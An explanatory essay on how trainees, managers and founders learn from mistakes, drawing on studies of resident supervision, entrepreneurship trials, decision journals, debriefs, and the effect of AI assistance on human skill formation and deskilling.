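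In 2018, Kathleen Finn and her colleagues reported a randomized trial of closer supervision at Massachusetts General Hospital. Senior doctors either joined residents' daily rounds on established patients or let the residents see those patients by themselves. There were about 91 errors per 1,000 patient-days when senior doctors joined and 108 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With senior doctors present, the most junior residents spoke less, and fewer of them felt autonomous. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain in safety, and it didn't test whether residents who had been left alone later became better doctors.

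Some freedom seems to be safe when supervisors choose the cases. Joseph Oliver and his colleagues (2022) examined operations at American veterans' hospitals and found that patients were no more likely to die or have complications when residents operated without a senior surgeon. Supervisors presumably kept the difficult operations for themselves, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* covers three hospitals in Taiwan, where residents worked alone before a senior doctor took part. Patients did no worse when residents worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes than when they did so for less than 30. When residents worked alone for more than two hours, patients were more likely to come back within three days, and their care cost more.

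Patients still have good reason to prefer experienced doctors. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* found ten studies that compared residents at different stages of training, and in six of them the senior residents' patients did better or were more satisfied. *Effects of the reduction of surgical residents' work hours* describes one hospital where closer supervision coincided with better results for patients. Graduated responsibility can reduce the risk to patients but can't eliminate it, because every new surgeon must eventually operate unsupervised for the first time.

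### Letting trainees make small mistakes

Supervisors sometimes see a mistake coming and let it happen. For "Whatever you cut, I can fix it" (2020), a paper whose title reflects one surgeon's attitude, Jennifer Klasen and her colleagues interviewed 19 clinical supervisors. The supervisors described 48 occasions when they had allowed a trainee to fail because they thought the lesson was worth the risk. The failures included mistakes in operations, drug doses, diagnoses and conversations with patients. Most of the supervisors thought patients had suffered little, and many had a plan for stepping in.

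The supervisors gave these accounts themselves, and they had reasons to remember the occasions that went well. Klasen didn't measure what the trainees learned or ask the patients. But the practice has two advantages over ordinary mistakes at work. The supervisor can limit the damage and explain to the trainee right away what went wrong. This may be the closest a hospital can get to the explained failures that helped people in Gok and Fyfe's experiments.

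A new manager's boss could do something similar. He might let her skip the reference check for a three-week temporary job, but he should probably insist on one if she is hiring someone to look after the company's money.

### Teaching founders to test their own ideas

Founders have no supervisor and risk their own money, but they can limit their losses by testing an idea cheaply before they commit to it. Arnaldo Camuffo and his colleagues have run four randomized trials to see whether founders can learn to do this. The first, published in 2020, involved 116 Italian start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined it with three later trials in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms.

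All the founders attended the same number of classes, with the same instructors and business tools. They learned how to interview customers, run surveys and compare two versions of a product. The control group could use these methods however they liked. The other group learned to use them as a scientist might:

1. Write down a theory of why customers would pay for the product.
2. Work out what should happen if the theory is right.
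3. Test that prediction.
4. Decide whether to continue, change the idea or drop it.

A founder in London who sold consumer electronics thought that customers don't understand technical details and only want to solve a particular problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and left the others listed as ordinary products. The cards advertised for specific devices sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business. If he had been wrong, he would have lost only a little time and a few sales.

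Over periods of up to 16 months, roughly 39% of the founders who learned this approach dropped their projects, compared with 29% of the control group. The trained founders were also 8 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change to their product or customers, and 4 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders more doubtful about their ideas and better at searching for alternatives.

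Dropping a bad idea early saves money, but nobody knows how many of the dropped projects would have succeeded, so revenue is an important check. Camuffo and colleagues report that firms in the trained group earned about €7,000 more on average, a statistically significant difference. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the effect on dropping projects. Revenue varied so much, from nothing at many firms to almost €1.5 million at one, that a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of about €12,000 either way. The published result depends on a method that treats founders taught together as a cluster, which can understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters.

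Both groups owned their decisions, so ownership can't explain the difference between them. In class, the trained founders had learned a method that changed what they did with their own results. This supports Brehmer's argument that people need to be taught how to learn from experience.

### Student investment funds

Some universities let students invest real money. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, has student teams manage part of its investments. These programs limit the harm students can do by keeping each portfolio small and setting rules about what they can buy.

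Students probably can't tell from their returns whether they are good at picking shares. Suppose a team beats the market by two percentage points a year through skill, and luck typically moves its yearly result six points either way. It would need about 71 years of results to have an 80% chance of detecting that skill (((1.96 + 0.84) × 6 / 2)² ≈ 71), and students stay for one or two. They could learn more from arguing for an investment in front of people who will question it. They could also make predictions they can check sooner, such as a company's sales next quarter.

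### Keeping a record of decisions

Someone who makes only a few important decisions a year can learn more from each one by writing down what she expects to happen, with a probability, her reasons, and a date for checking the result. This protects her from hindsight bias and gives her a definite estimate to compare with what happened.

In one made-up entry, a manager filling a sales job must choose between a former schoolteacher and a candidate with five years in sales.

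| When | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Before the offer | **Decision:** hire the teacher. **Forecast:** 70% that he meets his sales target in the first year. In the past, 60% of new hires met it. |
| | **Reasons:** he gave the best practice sales call, and his reference was strong. **Main doubt:** he has never had to find his own customers. |
| | **Early sign:** 80% that he is holding ten customer meetings a month by the third month. |
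| After three months | He holds five meetings a month. Squared error: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. |
| After a year | He misses the target. Squared error: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecast of 60% would have scored 0.36. |
| Explanation | He turned as many of his meetings into sales as his colleagues did, but had half as many meetings. |
| Lesson | Add an interview exercise on finding customers. After ten more hires, check whether people who did well on it hold more meetings. |

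One miss doesn't show that her forecast was wrong. She would need to compare her average score over many hires with what she would have scored by giving everyone 60%.

She learns more from the reasons she recorded than from the score. Without them, she might have decided that teachers can't sell and never hired another. She can see from the record that the practice call was a reasonable guide to how he would sell, and that she had noticed the weakness that mattered but done nothing to test it. Her explanation is still a guess based on one person, so she plans to check it on later hires.

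Most of the evidence for keeping such records is indirect. It comes from forecasters who did better when they had to answer for their accuracy or had seen their past results. But feedback often left Sieck and Arkes's participants as overconfident as before, and a manager who files away her scores without asking why her forecasts were wrong might not improve either.

### After-action reviews

People who review their own decisions tend to protect their pride, so it helps to involve others. The US Army has used after-action reviews for decades, and hospitals and airlines have adopted them, often calling them debriefs. A review of the hire above could go like this:

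1. **What did we intend?** The manager reads out her forecast and reasons from the record.
2. **What happened?** The new hire's supervisor and colleagues give their own accounts, and the group checks them against the sales figures.
3. **Why was there a difference?** The group considers luck as well as mistakes, and asks what went well.
4. **What will we do next time?** Someone takes responsibility for adding the new exercise to interviews.

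*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), also tells teams to discuss how to repeat what worked. In Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi's 2005 study of navigation exercises, Israeli soldiers who reviewed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who reviewed only their failures.

In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, focused on a specific event, aimed to improve rather than judge, and had at least two sources of information. A private diary doesn't meet this definition, so the manager's record is only the starting point for a review.

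| Type of debrief | Samples | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 |
| All except three unusually large results | 43 | 0.54 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 |
| After a simulated task | 40 | 0.70 |
| After real work | 6 | 0.56 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the overall result as a 25% improvement, and other writers often repeat the figure. It means that the average person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who hadn't, instead of 50%. It doesn't mean that people got 25% more done, but the gain is still large for sessions that averaged 18 minutes. Video recordings made little difference.

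A later meta-analysis by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) covered 61 studies. Muñoz et al. (2022) report that it found an average gain of 0.79 standard deviations. However, the Australian Catholic University rates the meta-analysis's quality as fairly low, partly because its checks for unpublished negative results produced mixed findings.

Debriefs probably do help, but most of this evidence comes from training exercises, where people remember what they did and can try again soon. Many of the studies also didn't assign people at random. A group that meets a year after a hire has much less information, and knowing how the hire turned out will affect how everyone judges the decision. One remedy is to have a colleague who doesn't know the result read the manager's record and assess the reasoning before the review begins.

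If the manager thinks her boss will use the review to decide her bonus, she has a reason to hide her doubts. A company that also wants to hold managers accountable for how they decide should do that separately.

### When AI makes the decisions

Beginners can now hand an AI system many of the tasks they would have learned from. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) with high school mathematics students. Access to a standard version of ChatGPT raised their practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints didn't lower their exam grades. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with unfamiliar software and gave half of them an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, those with the assistant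 averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. The difference in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Four people who let the assistant write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant.

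Experienced people may also lose skills, though the evidence from medicine conflicts. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who check the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics started using AI to help, the doctors found at least one growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used such a system, and found no significant change in their unaided performance. The doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI for other patients, so any loss of skill may be temporary. AI might even help beginners learn what to look for. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in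 *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that three doctors who had trained with AI later worked without it and found growths in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for three who had trained conventionally. With only three doctors in each group, individual differences between them could explain the result.

Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but deciding first may not be enough for people to learn if the system then supplies the answer. In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested this with decisions about nutrition. People who chose first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but didn't learn. People did learn when they saw only the explanation and had to decide for themselves. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), 49% of students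 said that the timing of AI help made a big difference to learning, but that is only their opinion. Tests without AI would at least show people what they can do alone. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found that those who seemed to rely more on AI improved slightly less, except among people who also qualified for contests that banned it. This is only suggestive, because Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt.

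### Who pays for a learner's mistakes?

The people put at risk by training often have the least choice about it. *Operative Exposure of a Surgical Trainee at a Tertiary Hospital in Kenya* describes a hospital where senior surgeons took part in all the planned operations but left emergency patients, who were the most seriously ill, to residents. The researchers could find only about half the records, so the exact pattern is uncertain. *Improving Patient Outcomes* discusses research in which students often treated patients without the patients' consent, and hospitals asked students to do work beyond their competence.

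Patients who know how hospitals work can avoid some of the risk of being treated by trainees. The surgeon Atul Gawande wrote in 2002 that when his baby son needed follow-up care for a heart condition, he chose a senior cardiologist over the trainee who had been looking after the boy. He knew that new doctors have to learn on somebody, and he admitted that his choice was unfair. If everyone who can avoid trainees does so, all the risk falls on patients who can't. Hospitals could spread it more evenly by telling all patients when a trainee is involved and assigning trainees by the difficulty of the case.

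In business, too, much of the harm from a learner's mistakes falls on other people. If a new manager hires the wrong person, the company loses some money, but that person may have left a secure job to join it. Having her boss review the choice before she makes an offer protects the candidate as well as the company.

The chance to learn isn't evenly shared either. In *Classroom to crisis*, South African nursing students on emergency placements say that poor supervision left them doing routine tasks instead of learning. Shari Meyerson and her colleagues reported in 2017 that female residents in chest surgery got less autonomy in the operating room than male residents. Managers may also give the first important decisions to people who already seem confident, and so never find out how well the others would have chosen. Rotating these decisions among everyone who has reached the right level would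 give more people practice and the company better evidence about who has good judgment.
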